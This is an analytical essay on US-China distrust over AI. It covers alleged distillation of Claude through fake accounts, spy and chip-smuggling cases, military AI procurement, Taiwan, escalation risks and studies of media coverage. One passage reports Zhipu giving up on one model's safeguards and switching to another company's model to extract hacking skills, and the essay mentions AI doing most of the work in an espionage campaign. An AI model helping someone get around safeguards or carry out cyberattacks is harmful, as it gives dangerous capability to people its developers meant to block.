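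The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to build on. Mistakes like these suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, but they do not clear the companies.

The evidence does not establish that distillation is the core of the companies' work. The agencies base this claim on the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of questions a company asks shows how much it wants the answers, and gives little indication of how much of its model's ability came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

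The judgement about Beijing is also weaker than it sounds. In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 80%. Officials in Beijing could also know that companies are distilling American models without having ordered it.

### Anthropic's allegations two days later

Anthropic's September report appeared two days after the advisory and was much more detailed. The company attributed campaigns "with high confidence" to seven Chinese laboratories, adding Xiaomi and SenseTime to the agencies' list and leaving out StepFun. The company counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than 23 million by Moonshot, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

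Alibaba's total was about five times the figure Anthropic had given the senators in June, but it covered a period about twice as long. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic complained, or it had been larger than Anthropic realised.

Since Anthropic does not offer its models in China, the laboratories got access to them through resellers. Some resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The laboratories mostly wanted the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, because another model can learn more from that reasoning than from the answer alone.

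Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude in secret, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, one of these customers was probably linked to the People's Liberation Army and had uploaded surveillance records of one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other customers were building a case-management system for a Chinese police force.

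If this is true, it complicates the claim about what the Chinese government knew. Officials in Beijing might tolerate the copying of American models, but they would hardly have approved of sending army surveillance records to an American company. The laboratories probably hid at least part of what they did from their own government as well as from Anthropic.

Anthropic also reported that Zhipu had tried to copy hacking skills from American models before it released GLM-5.3, which Zhou praised for outscoring Mythos 5 on one test. Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. Some of GLM-5.3's ability may therefore have come from American models. Copying is unlikely to fully explain it, though, because Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, and a model that outscores one it never copied must have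 gained some of its ability in another way.

No court or independent body has checked any of these figures. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its chief executive supports restrictions on chip sales to China. Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem, but they also compete with the accused companies. The agencies may have relied on data from the US companies, in which case their advisory does not independently confirm Anthropic's report.

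### China's defence of distillation

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory on September 9th. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. Some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

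None of the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had responded to a similar accusation in 2025. Its researchers told the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models.

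*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying the accusation against Alibaba was an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was on Anthropic's list less than three months later.

The two sides disagree less about distillation than they appear to. The American agencies and Anthropic accept it as a legitimate method but object to fake accounts, stolen cards and broken terms of use. In its statement, the ministry defended the method but did not discuss how the companies got access. The comparison with American companies that distil Chinese models is also incomplete, because a developer that publishes an open-weight model has usually given others permission to build on it.

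The charge of double standards is stronger on other points. American AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. Chinese engineers could also point out that they have no legitimate way to buy access to Claude.

Breaking a company's terms of use is much less serious than breaking a treaty, but any agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to bind these same laboratories, and Beijing would have to make them comply. An American official who believes Anthropic's account would doubt that the laboratories would do so, even if Xi were sincere.

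### Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and Megaspeed

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was passing information to Beijing. On November 8th Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, apologised to his employees for being unfaithful to his wife. He resigned four days later, after reports of another affair with an Nvidia executive (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*).

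Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, but neither he nor Nvidia named the woman. The Times identified her as Alice Huang. The claim that she was a spy comes from leaks about an intelligence assessment. According to the reporting summarised in TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026), a memo circulated among senior American officials in the spring said that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to learn about AI chips and possibly to influence Jensen Huang. American agencies had kept her under electronic surveillance for at least a year. They may well have learned a lot, but the public cannot see any of it.

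China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated and "nothing but smears against China", according to ChinaTechNews' *What we know* (2026). According to Trump, Jensen Huang told him that he, Huang, had "absolutely no idea" she was a spy. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Trump said the FBI was also looking into the matter.

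Even if she was a spy, it would be hard to show that she changed anything, because Jensen Huang had lobbied for years to sell more chips to China and had an obvious commercial reason for it. Nvidia's spokesman pointed out that Beijing had strictly limited imports of the company's chips, which is odd if its spies were working to obtain them. But the Ministry of State Security might want technical details of chips that other Chinese officials didn't want to depend on.

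Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Alice Huang controlled, is alleged to have smuggled chips to China, which it denies. It rented computing power in South-East Asia to Alibaba. Renting out chips abroad is different from shipping them to China, but the Commerce Department moved to restrict that kind of arrangement.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026), The Information reported that Alice Huang and her relatives built a network of companies that helped move about 240,000 restricted chips into China. According to other allegations, the shipments were worth $7.5 billion or more. That would be about $31,000 a chip, which is believable, but Reuters could not verify the reports.

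Singapore has investigated Megaspeed and published its conclusion. The authorities questioned Alice Huang and confiscated her passport in 2025. They found too little evidence that she had committed a crime, but they suspected her of giving "inaccurate information" to play down her role at the company and barred her from returning to Singapore.

Prosecutors have proved smuggling in other cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Hsu had still broken the law as it stood, but the timing made it harder for Washington to argue that the H200 was too dangerous for China to have.

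### Chinese accusations against the NSA

In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. Phone networks, banks and power grids need accurate clocks, so tampering with the centre could disrupt much of the country. The ministry said the NSA had taken data from employees' phones starting in 2022, later used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers, and attacked its internal networks with 42 tools between August 2023 and June 2024. American officials did not respond to the details, and repeated that China was the most active cyber threat to the United States.

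China's computer emergency response team published a technical analysis comparing some of the attackers' software with NSA tools that leaked in 2017. This is more evidence than Anthropic offered when it blamed China for the 2025 hacking campaign. It is still not strong, since anyone could have adapted the tools after they leaked, and all the published evidence comes from the Chinese state. The NSA is capable of such an operation, and a country's time service would be a natural target.

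In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin offered rewards for three people they accused of working for the NSA and attacking computer systems during the Asian Winter Games. This was the closest Chinese equivalent to a US indictment of foreign hackers, and like many of those indictments, it is unlikely to lead to a trial.

That January, DeepSeek had reported large-scale attacks on its services just as R1 was becoming famous. Chinese state media cited a security company that had traced attacks to American internet addresses. Hackers often rent or hijack machines in other countries, so the address of the machine that sent the traffic is weak evidence of who carried out the attack.

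The best public evidence supporting Chinese suspicion of the United States predates all of these cases. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The White House did not deny the break-in in its reply, but said it did not give such intelligence to American companies to help them compete.

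The reply relied on a distinction that Washington takes seriously, between spying for national security and stealing for commercial gain. The 2015 agreement between the two presidents did the same. Many Chinese officials find the distinction unconvincing when the target is a Chinese company and the United States later restricts that company's business. The line is even less clear with AI, because a model's design can be both a trade secret and a military asset.

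### Fear of Mythos

The main Chinese concern about Claude Mythos is what Americans could do with it. Chen Yixin's September essay named the model as one that makes cyberattacks cheaper. Lee said officials first dismissed the alarm as hype, then began to worry about Chinese networks.

Anthropic's 2025 report gives Beijing a reason to worry. If an earlier, weaker Claude model could do most of the work in an espionage campaign, a stronger one could presumably do more for American intelligence agencies. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. That is only partly reassuring for Beijing, because anything an American agency did with Anthropic's permission would probably not count as malicious.

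Anthropic also fears these abilities in Chinese hands. According to Chen and Zhang, the company warned in its letter to the senators that distillation could help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner. So neither side wants the other to have a tool that it would consider defensive in its own hands. Jervis's theory predicts this fear when defensive and offensive weapons look alike, even if neither country misuses the model.

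Chen also warned about Chinese users who paste sensitive material into foreign AI products. Anthropic's September report supports this warning, describing an army-linked user's surveillance records, working passwords from major Chinese companies, and an engineer's code for a state-owned enterprise. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with governments and says AI providers will increasingly see activity that governments cannot.

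An American reader would probably see this as a company responsibly reporting abuse, while a Chinese security official would more likely notice that an American company had read the Chinese army's files and told the public about them. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward their customers' requests, they were partly at fault, but the official would have good reason to tighten the rules on American models either way.

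### Which cases become public

These cases become known only if someone detects them and chooses to publish them, so they may not be representative. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable cases it found, not typical misuse. The company also sees only activity on its own models.

The United States also makes more information about espionage public than China does, though neither country's spies announce their own successes. American prosecutors try cases in open court, and American newspapers print leaks from their own country's intelligence agencies. Chinese courts usually hear espionage cases in private, and Chinese newspapers do not print leaks from the Ministry of State Security.

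Suppose the United States and China each break into 100 of the other's computer systems, and each detects 30 of the break-ins against it. If the United States publishes ten cases and China publishes three, a reader who counts published cases will conclude that China hacks more than three times as much as the United States, although both carried out the same number of break-ins.

Governments also choose when to publish their accusations. The American agencies released their advisory about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA during a dispute over rare earths. The timing suggests that officials had aims beyond warning potential victims, though it does not make either accusation false.

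Both governments could also be behaving worse than the record shows, since some cases are unpublished. Officials who see secret intelligence may have better reasons for distrust than the public does. But the evidence they see is selective too, because their agencies collect evidence of what the other side does to them and rarely tell them how their own side's spying looks to its targets.

The table ranks the cases by how strong the public evidence is that the alleged act took place. A separate column covers evidence of a government's role.

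| Case | Public evidence of the act | Public evidence of a government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global: chip smuggling | Guilty pleas | None |
| Ding: theft from Google | Jury verdict that the judge upheld; Ding is appealing | The judge found it insufficient |
| Chinese laboratories: distillation with fake accounts | Detailed company reports, with similar claims from rivals and US agencies | US agencies' unexplained judgement that Beijing probably knew |
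| Hacking campaign of 2025 | Anthropic's report on activity it observed | Anthropic's assertion, without reasons |
| NSA: intrusion into the time service | Chinese ministry's statement and technical analysis | Resemblance to leaked NSA tools |
| Megaspeed: chip smuggling | Unverified press reports; Singapore found too little evidence of a crime | None |
| Alice Huang: spying | Leaks about an intelligence assessment | The same leaks |
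| Mythos: American use against China | None; the fear is about what the model can do | None |

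## Evidence from military programmes

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Pentagon are both lawfully buying AI for use in war, and each has to plan for a war against the other. Each can therefore alarm the other without any theft, smuggling or hacking.

### What each armed force wants AI for

Chinese strategists describe the PLA's modernisation in three steps: the first brought in modern machinery, the second adds networks and data, and the third, which they call "intelligentization", adds AI. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA is working on the second and third steps together. It wants to collect huge amounts of data and have AI analyse it, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. Its doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by attacking the systems that hold the enemy's forces together, such as communication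 networks, sensors and command systems, and AI would help to find the weak points.

In July 2026 Xi told the Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He said the purpose was to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests.

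American officials have been blunter. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. In his strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and asks for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. One of the memo's seven lead projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

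The memo refers to "adversaries" without naming China, but almost any Chinese reader would worry about Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he meant the alignment of AI systems, he seems to accept weapons that might not do what people intend. But the memo does not define "alignment", and he may have meant only that officials need not all agree before acting.

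Much of the American money is going into drones. On September 30th 2026, within days of Xi's visit to Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. He presented it as a lesson from the war in Ukraine, but also spoke of military dominance "for decades to come" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants it to start work by October 2027. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

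The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and counter-drone defences, triple its earlier spending, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). Hegseth also sought $50 billion for autonomous systems through a special budget bill (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). The two sums may overlap. The Drone Dominance programme aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027, mostly cheap ones for one-way attacks.

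### What Chinese contract notices show

The PLA advertises many of its smaller AI contracts in public, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of these notices. The notices are better evidence than speeches because they show what the PLA has decided to buy.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at who won the contracts. They used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, and checked some of the model's work by hand. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with ties to the defence sector. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies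 that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010.

These findings support part of the American fear of military-civil fusion. About 250 seemingly private companies had repeatedly worked for the PLA, and American sanctions covered very few of them. Universities also took part. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI contracts in two years, including one for a maritime "kill-web", a network that links sensors to weapons. However, 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied, which suggests that many companies want the PLA's money but does not show that the PLA can take technology from an unwilling company.

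The contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. From May to December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 notices, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023, although the paper gives the increase as 16%.

Probasco and colleagues studied what the PLA asked for, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. A language model sorted and translated the documents. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and referred back to the Chinese text. They found requests for software that could:

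- recognise ships, vehicles and camouflaged soldiers
- predict unrest and political tension from news and social media
- detect submarines and work out the orbits of satellites
- make deepfakes, and detect them
- control more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles

Many of the requests allowed only three to six months for the work. Some asked for chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, or for models from DeepSeek. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses similar documents to argue for tight chip controls. The documents support Washington's claim that chips sold to civilians can end up helping the PLA, though a request for chips does not prove that any arrived.

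Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, so it is hard to know how much the PLA cares about submarines compared with, say, guarding its bases. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers left out citations to individual requests due to their sensitivity. The researchers also note that the Chinese word for "target" can mean an object that software is meant to recognise, so some requests for "target detection" in space may have nothing to do with shooting.

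### American contracts and American wars

The fairest comparison of the two countries' purchases is now old, covering contracts from April to November 2020. CSET researchers sorted 300 American and 119 Chinese military AI contracts into seven categories, such as reconnaissance and target recognition. The two armed forces gave similar uses similar attention, especially autonomous vehicles and reconnaissance, and both bought from many small suppliers. The pandemic had disrupted purchasing, and many records fit none of the categories, so the results may not apply to other years. But they are what the structural explanation of distrust would predict, and they make it harder for either government to claim that only the other is militarising AI.

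The United States has gone further than China in using AI in combat. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces also used AI in their campaign against Iran. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) says these operations show an American advantage over China's military, whose AI ambitions it describes as "clear but untested".

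In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, about the two campaigns and about the Pentagon's demand that AI companies allow unrestricted military use of their products. Jiang replied that humans must keep control of all weapons that use AI, according to China Daily (2026). In the text published by Qiushi, he also condemned the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty and warned that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. He did not mention the PLA's own requests for AI that finds targets.

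The Pentagon's demand followed from Hegseth's memo, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. American officials often argue that a Chinese company could not refuse the PLA. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, and publicly declined to drop some of its limits, but the government then told agencies to phase out its products. Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Chinese scholar Jiang Tianjiao, who thinks that language models are still too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons and that the American push could start a global arms race.

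Both governments describe their military AI as a response to the other's actions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) responds to reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called the plan an answer to "what's coming out of China". The ministry's spokeswoman said the United States had long been the main source of instability in cyberspace. Americans point to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that may have been preparation for disrupting American infrastructure.

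Some Chinese scholars are more even-handed. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and might fight to defend it. According to Seawaves' *Chinese propaganda on US 2026 National Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy promises a "strong denial defense" along the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. "Denial" means making an attack fail rather than punishing the attacker afterwards. In South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, a CSET researcher says the PLA was buying AI to wargame Taiwan operations and track American warships.

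An army invading Taiwan would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold off an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. If the United States bought thousands of autonomous drones to defend Taiwan, an American planner would consider them as defensive as a minefield, because they would threaten only an invading force.

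A Chinese planner would see the drones as foreign weapons meant to keep China out of its own territory. The drones might also make Taiwan's leaders confident enough to declare independence. A drone that can sink a landing craft can also sink a patrol boat or, if a ship carries it close enough, attack a port on the mainland.

The drones' range offers China some reassurance. In Drone Dominance's second round of tests, all 11 models that officials evaluated at long distance flew 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). That is enough to defend a beach but only about a ninth of the way across the Taiwan Strait. However, this reassurance is limited because the same factories could later make drones that fly further, and Chinese planners have to think years ahead.

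The same thing happens with Chinese purchases. A PLA officer might want a system that controls 80 aircraft at once so that it can keep American warships away from China's coast. In Taipei and Washington, the system would look like preparation for a blockade or a landing.

Offence and defence look alike here, as in Jervis's security dilemma, but the two sides also have incompatible aims over Taiwan. Washington thinks it is defending Taiwan's self-rule, and Beijing thinks it is defending China's territory. If drones turn out to favour the defender, Washington will consider the strait safer because Beijing has lost a military option it wants to keep. Some of the distrust therefore comes from these aims, much as it did between the United States and Japan in the 1930s, and would remain even if each side knew exactly what the other's drones could do.

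### Faster decisions in a crisis

Both armed forces want AI to help them decide faster, which adds to Xiao's worry that officials would have too little time to investigate an alarming incident. If Chinese software monitored 1,000 American ship and aircraft movements a year, none of them an attack, and wrongly flagged 1% as hostile, it would raise ten false alarms. An officer would have time to check each one in a calm month, but might not during a standoff over Taiwan, especially if superiors feared that the Americans' software was faster.

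Probasco and colleagues also worry that AI could complicate military signalling. When an American president moves an aircraft carrier as a warning, the warning works only if Chinese leaders understand it. If they come to rely on software to summarise world news and military movements, Washington will have to guess how the carrier's movement will appear in those summaries. The PLA may depend on such tools more than other armed forces do, because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. But good software could also prevent mistakes, for example by showing that a supposed attack force was on a routine exercise.

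The evidence for this fear is mostly about intentions. The Chinese requests and Hegseth's memo show that both armed forces want speed, but there is no public case of AI worsening a real crisis between them. In a wargame published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. However, this was a single game, and the players were guessing how future machines would behave.

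*Hands on the Trigger* recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system kills, with exceptions. That might be enough time to stop an obvious mistake, but not to telephone anyone.

### Losing control of automated weapons

Automated weapons have already killed friendly forces by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misclassified a British jet and an American one as enemy missiles and shot both down. The Patriot was much simpler than today's AI, and its crews could stop it from firing.

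Newer evidence concerns haste in both militaries. Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The PLA's deadlines of three to six months also leave little time for testing. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts have complained about the PLA's weak standards for testing and evaluation and the difficulty of building trustworthy AI. Rushed testing makes accidents more likely, but a three-month contract may only be for a prototype that never reaches a combat unit.

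Both governments say that humans should stay in control, and their presidents reached an understanding along those lines in November 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that earlier that year both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, even as the Chinese delegation promoted "human-centered" military AI. A country can have many reasons not to sign, so the refusals are weak evidence of how either would use its weapons, but they left each side without another commitment from the other.

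### Threats to nuclear forces

A country with nuclear weapons is safest when no enemy can destroy all of them in a first strike. The United States relies heavily on submarines for this protection because they are hard to find. The PLA's requests include AI to recognise submarines by their sound, maps of ocean noise, temperature and salinity that would make unusual objects stand out, and a "global" system that would use satellites to help analyse the undersea environment.

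Probasco and colleagues connect these requests to a war over Taiwan, in which China would mainly want to find the submarines that attack ships. But the same method may also find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and American admirals cannot assume that China would use it only on attack submarines. Chinese commanders have similar worries. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States and hides many of its missiles by moving them on trucks, which American AI might learn to find in satellite pictures.

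Attacks on satellites and command systems are another danger. The PLA's doctrine is to strike them early, and some American satellites used in conventional war also warn of nuclear attack. If China disabled one during a conflict over Taiwan, Washington might think a nuclear strike was coming.

There is less public evidence for the fear about nuclear forces than for the other two. The PLA's requests show that it wants to find submarines but do not show that it can, and ocean noise may prevent even very good software from detecting them. Neither country publishes how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. The two governments' 2024 statement on keeping humans in control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not software used to find submarines or to tell leaders whether an attack has begun.

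### Whether each side overrates the other

There is a good case that Americans have overrated China's military AI. People in Washington used to cite a projection that the Chinese government would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. CSET later examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from that year, taken from a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records, and estimated that the PLA was spending between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year. The Record's *China’s PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* notes that the American armed forces spent about as much on AI. The $70 billion projection covered the whole government, so it is not directly comparable with CSET's estimate, but anyone who took it for a military budget would have greatly overestimated the PLA's spending.

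Chinese experts doubt the PLA's data, its sensors and its ability to keep communications working in a major war. In his July speech, Xi called for a continued fight against corruption in the armed forces and better supervision of major projects. Chinese planners could overrate the Americans just as easily. In Drone Dominance's first round of tests, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometres. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after that round and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second, which would still leave it far short of 200,000. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024.

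But the public record could also make either country look weaker than it is. The PLA's notices leave out secret contracts, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among the requests. Hegseth's memo has a classified annex. American drones improved a great deal between the two rounds of tests, which were only months apart.

Contracts cannot show whether a system works, whether soldiers trust it or whether anyone still uses it a year later, and parades show even less. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the land, air and sea drones that the PLA displayed at China's parade in September 2025. Nobody watching could tell how much the drones could do without a human operator.

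Exercises are more informative, but the people who plan them choose the conditions. American operators flew the second round of drone tests in Colorado, far from salt water and Chinese jamming. Even the campaigns in Venezuela and Iran were against much weaker opponents, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. A software update can also change what a drone does without changing how it looks, so a foreign observer who judged last year's exercise correctly may be wrong about the same drone today.

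## Studies of news coverage and of who promotes the race story

Most Americans and Chinese know about chip rules, spy cases and military contracts only from news reports and social media. If these portrayals cause much of the distrust, it matters a great deal which facts they emphasise and who supplied them. Researchers have studied American coverage of China more than Chinese coverage of America.

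### How researchers measure coverage

In a content analysis, researchers collect articles, write a list of categories and assign each article to them, which they call coding. Some categories are simple, such as whether an article is favourable. Others are frames, meaning the kind of story an article presents its subject as. A reporter could write about a new Chinese model as a scientific result, as business news about cheap software or as a move in a contest with America, and all three articles could be accurate.

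In a careful study, two people code some of the same articles to check whether they agree. Computers can cover more text than human coders. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post portrayed the contest for AI leadership. It combined coding by hand with a program that searched 3,055 articles for the names of people, companies and countries. More recent studies often use a language model to read the articles.

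Counts like these don't measure how coverage changes readers' opinions. Readers skip articles, doubt them or choose a newspaper whose views they already share, and editors may follow readers' opinions as much as shape them. Surveys and experiments are better suited to measuring that effect.

### American newspapers on Chinese technology

Researchers coded 2,106 New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles about Chinese digital technology, including AI. They chose one main frame for each article and judged about 75% of the articles neutral in tone, 20% negative and 5% positive.

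| Main frame | New York Times | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| Threat | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| Confrontation | 26.9% | 17.0% |
| Cooperation | 7.0% | 3.3% |

Reporters can evidently describe a contest without hostile language. But about four in ten of the competition articles were ordinary business news about companies seeking the same customers. The articles also seem to be older than stated. The given period is 2016 to 2023, but the yearly counts reach the full total by 2020, so the figures probably describe coverage from before ChatGPT.

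*Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) covered a longer period, from 2008 to 2024, and added the Washington Post to the same two newspapers. Yang and Zhang searched for nine subjects that had repeatedly appeared on an annual list of China's top scientific achievements. The subjects included spaceflight, quantum technology and high-speed rail, but not AI. They read widely to draft their frames, then coded 356 articles.

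They concluded that these newspapers rarely frame Chinese science in scientific terms. Economic frames made up 36% of the total, political frames 29% and scientific frames 20%. Thirty-six articles described harm to society and four described benefits. Some of the criticism was inconsistent. The newspapers complained that high-speed trains ran nearly empty, but also that passengers had to buy tickets from touts. They condemned Chinese state planning in some articles and praised it in others that urged the US government to spend more on research.

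Yang and Zhang's figures only partly support their conclusion. Their counts for the separate subjects add up to 137 articles with a scientific frame, but their overall count is 77. If the separate counts are right, scientific frames made up 28% of the total, slightly more than political ones. Yang and Zhang also do not report whether a second person coded the articles the same way.

In the separate counts, 41% of the articles on space, quantum technology and four other subjects on which China had claimed a world first or a world best described a technological contest between countries. Almost none of the articles on clean energy, high-speed rail and passenger aircraft did, though many described commercial competition. This roughly fits the structural explanation, because talk of a national race appeared mostly where China was close to the lead.

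American newspapers are also fairly negative about AI itself. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI and classify it as positive, neutral or negative. The articles came from 12 news organisations and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of articles from the North American group, which consisted of three American newspapers and a Canadian one, were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. Risk, greed and bias appeared more often in the North American morals than in the others, while cooperation and competitiveness appeared less often. The result for competitiveness is surprising if American newspapers are preoccupied with a race.

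The models also assessed 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI and rated 41% of the North American ones negative. Piper and Pearman think that a general habit of negative reporting explains much of the difference. If so, some of the hostility that Chinese readers notice in American articles about China reflects how American newspapers cover most subjects, including American companies. But the evidence for a general habit is weaker than it looks, because the published questions were about how each article represented AI. The 41% figure may therefore not measure how negative the articles were about their main subjects.

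### Chinese outlets on AI and America

The Chinese outlets in that study were China Daily and the South China Morning Post. Piper and Pearman's coefficients imply that about 13% of these outlets' AI articles were negative, compared with about 25% of their other articles. This gap in favor of AI was larger than in any other region. But the two newspapers are a poor guide to what most Chinese people read, because both publish in English and more than half of the AI articles came from the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, an AI developer.

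*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* similarly found that British and American newspapers focused on lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian ones emphasised growth and technological leadership. Van Noort's 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found pride and optimism and almost no discussion of risk. Party publications have since discussed the risks more openly, as Qing did in Qiushi.

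Researchers compared coverage of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in 14 English-language articles from Chinese media and 13 from Western media, using software to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. About two-thirds of the sentences in both groups were neutral. In the Chinese articles, 18% were positive and 17% negative, compared with 8% and 27% in the Western ones. Chinese media complained about technical and ethical problems, and Western media about falling share prices, security and geopolitics. With only 27 articles, though, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference.

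The studies above concern AI in general or Chinese AI. The best large study of Chinese coverage of the United States is about politics more broadly. Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* examines 1,776 People's Daily editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. It identifies three hostile storylines, including one that America is a dangerous hegemon that wants to harm China and one about America's moral and social failings. The newspaper promoted all three more aggressively from about 2018 or 2019. Washington imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted Huawei in those years, so the editorials may have been a response to American conduct as well as a cause of distrust.

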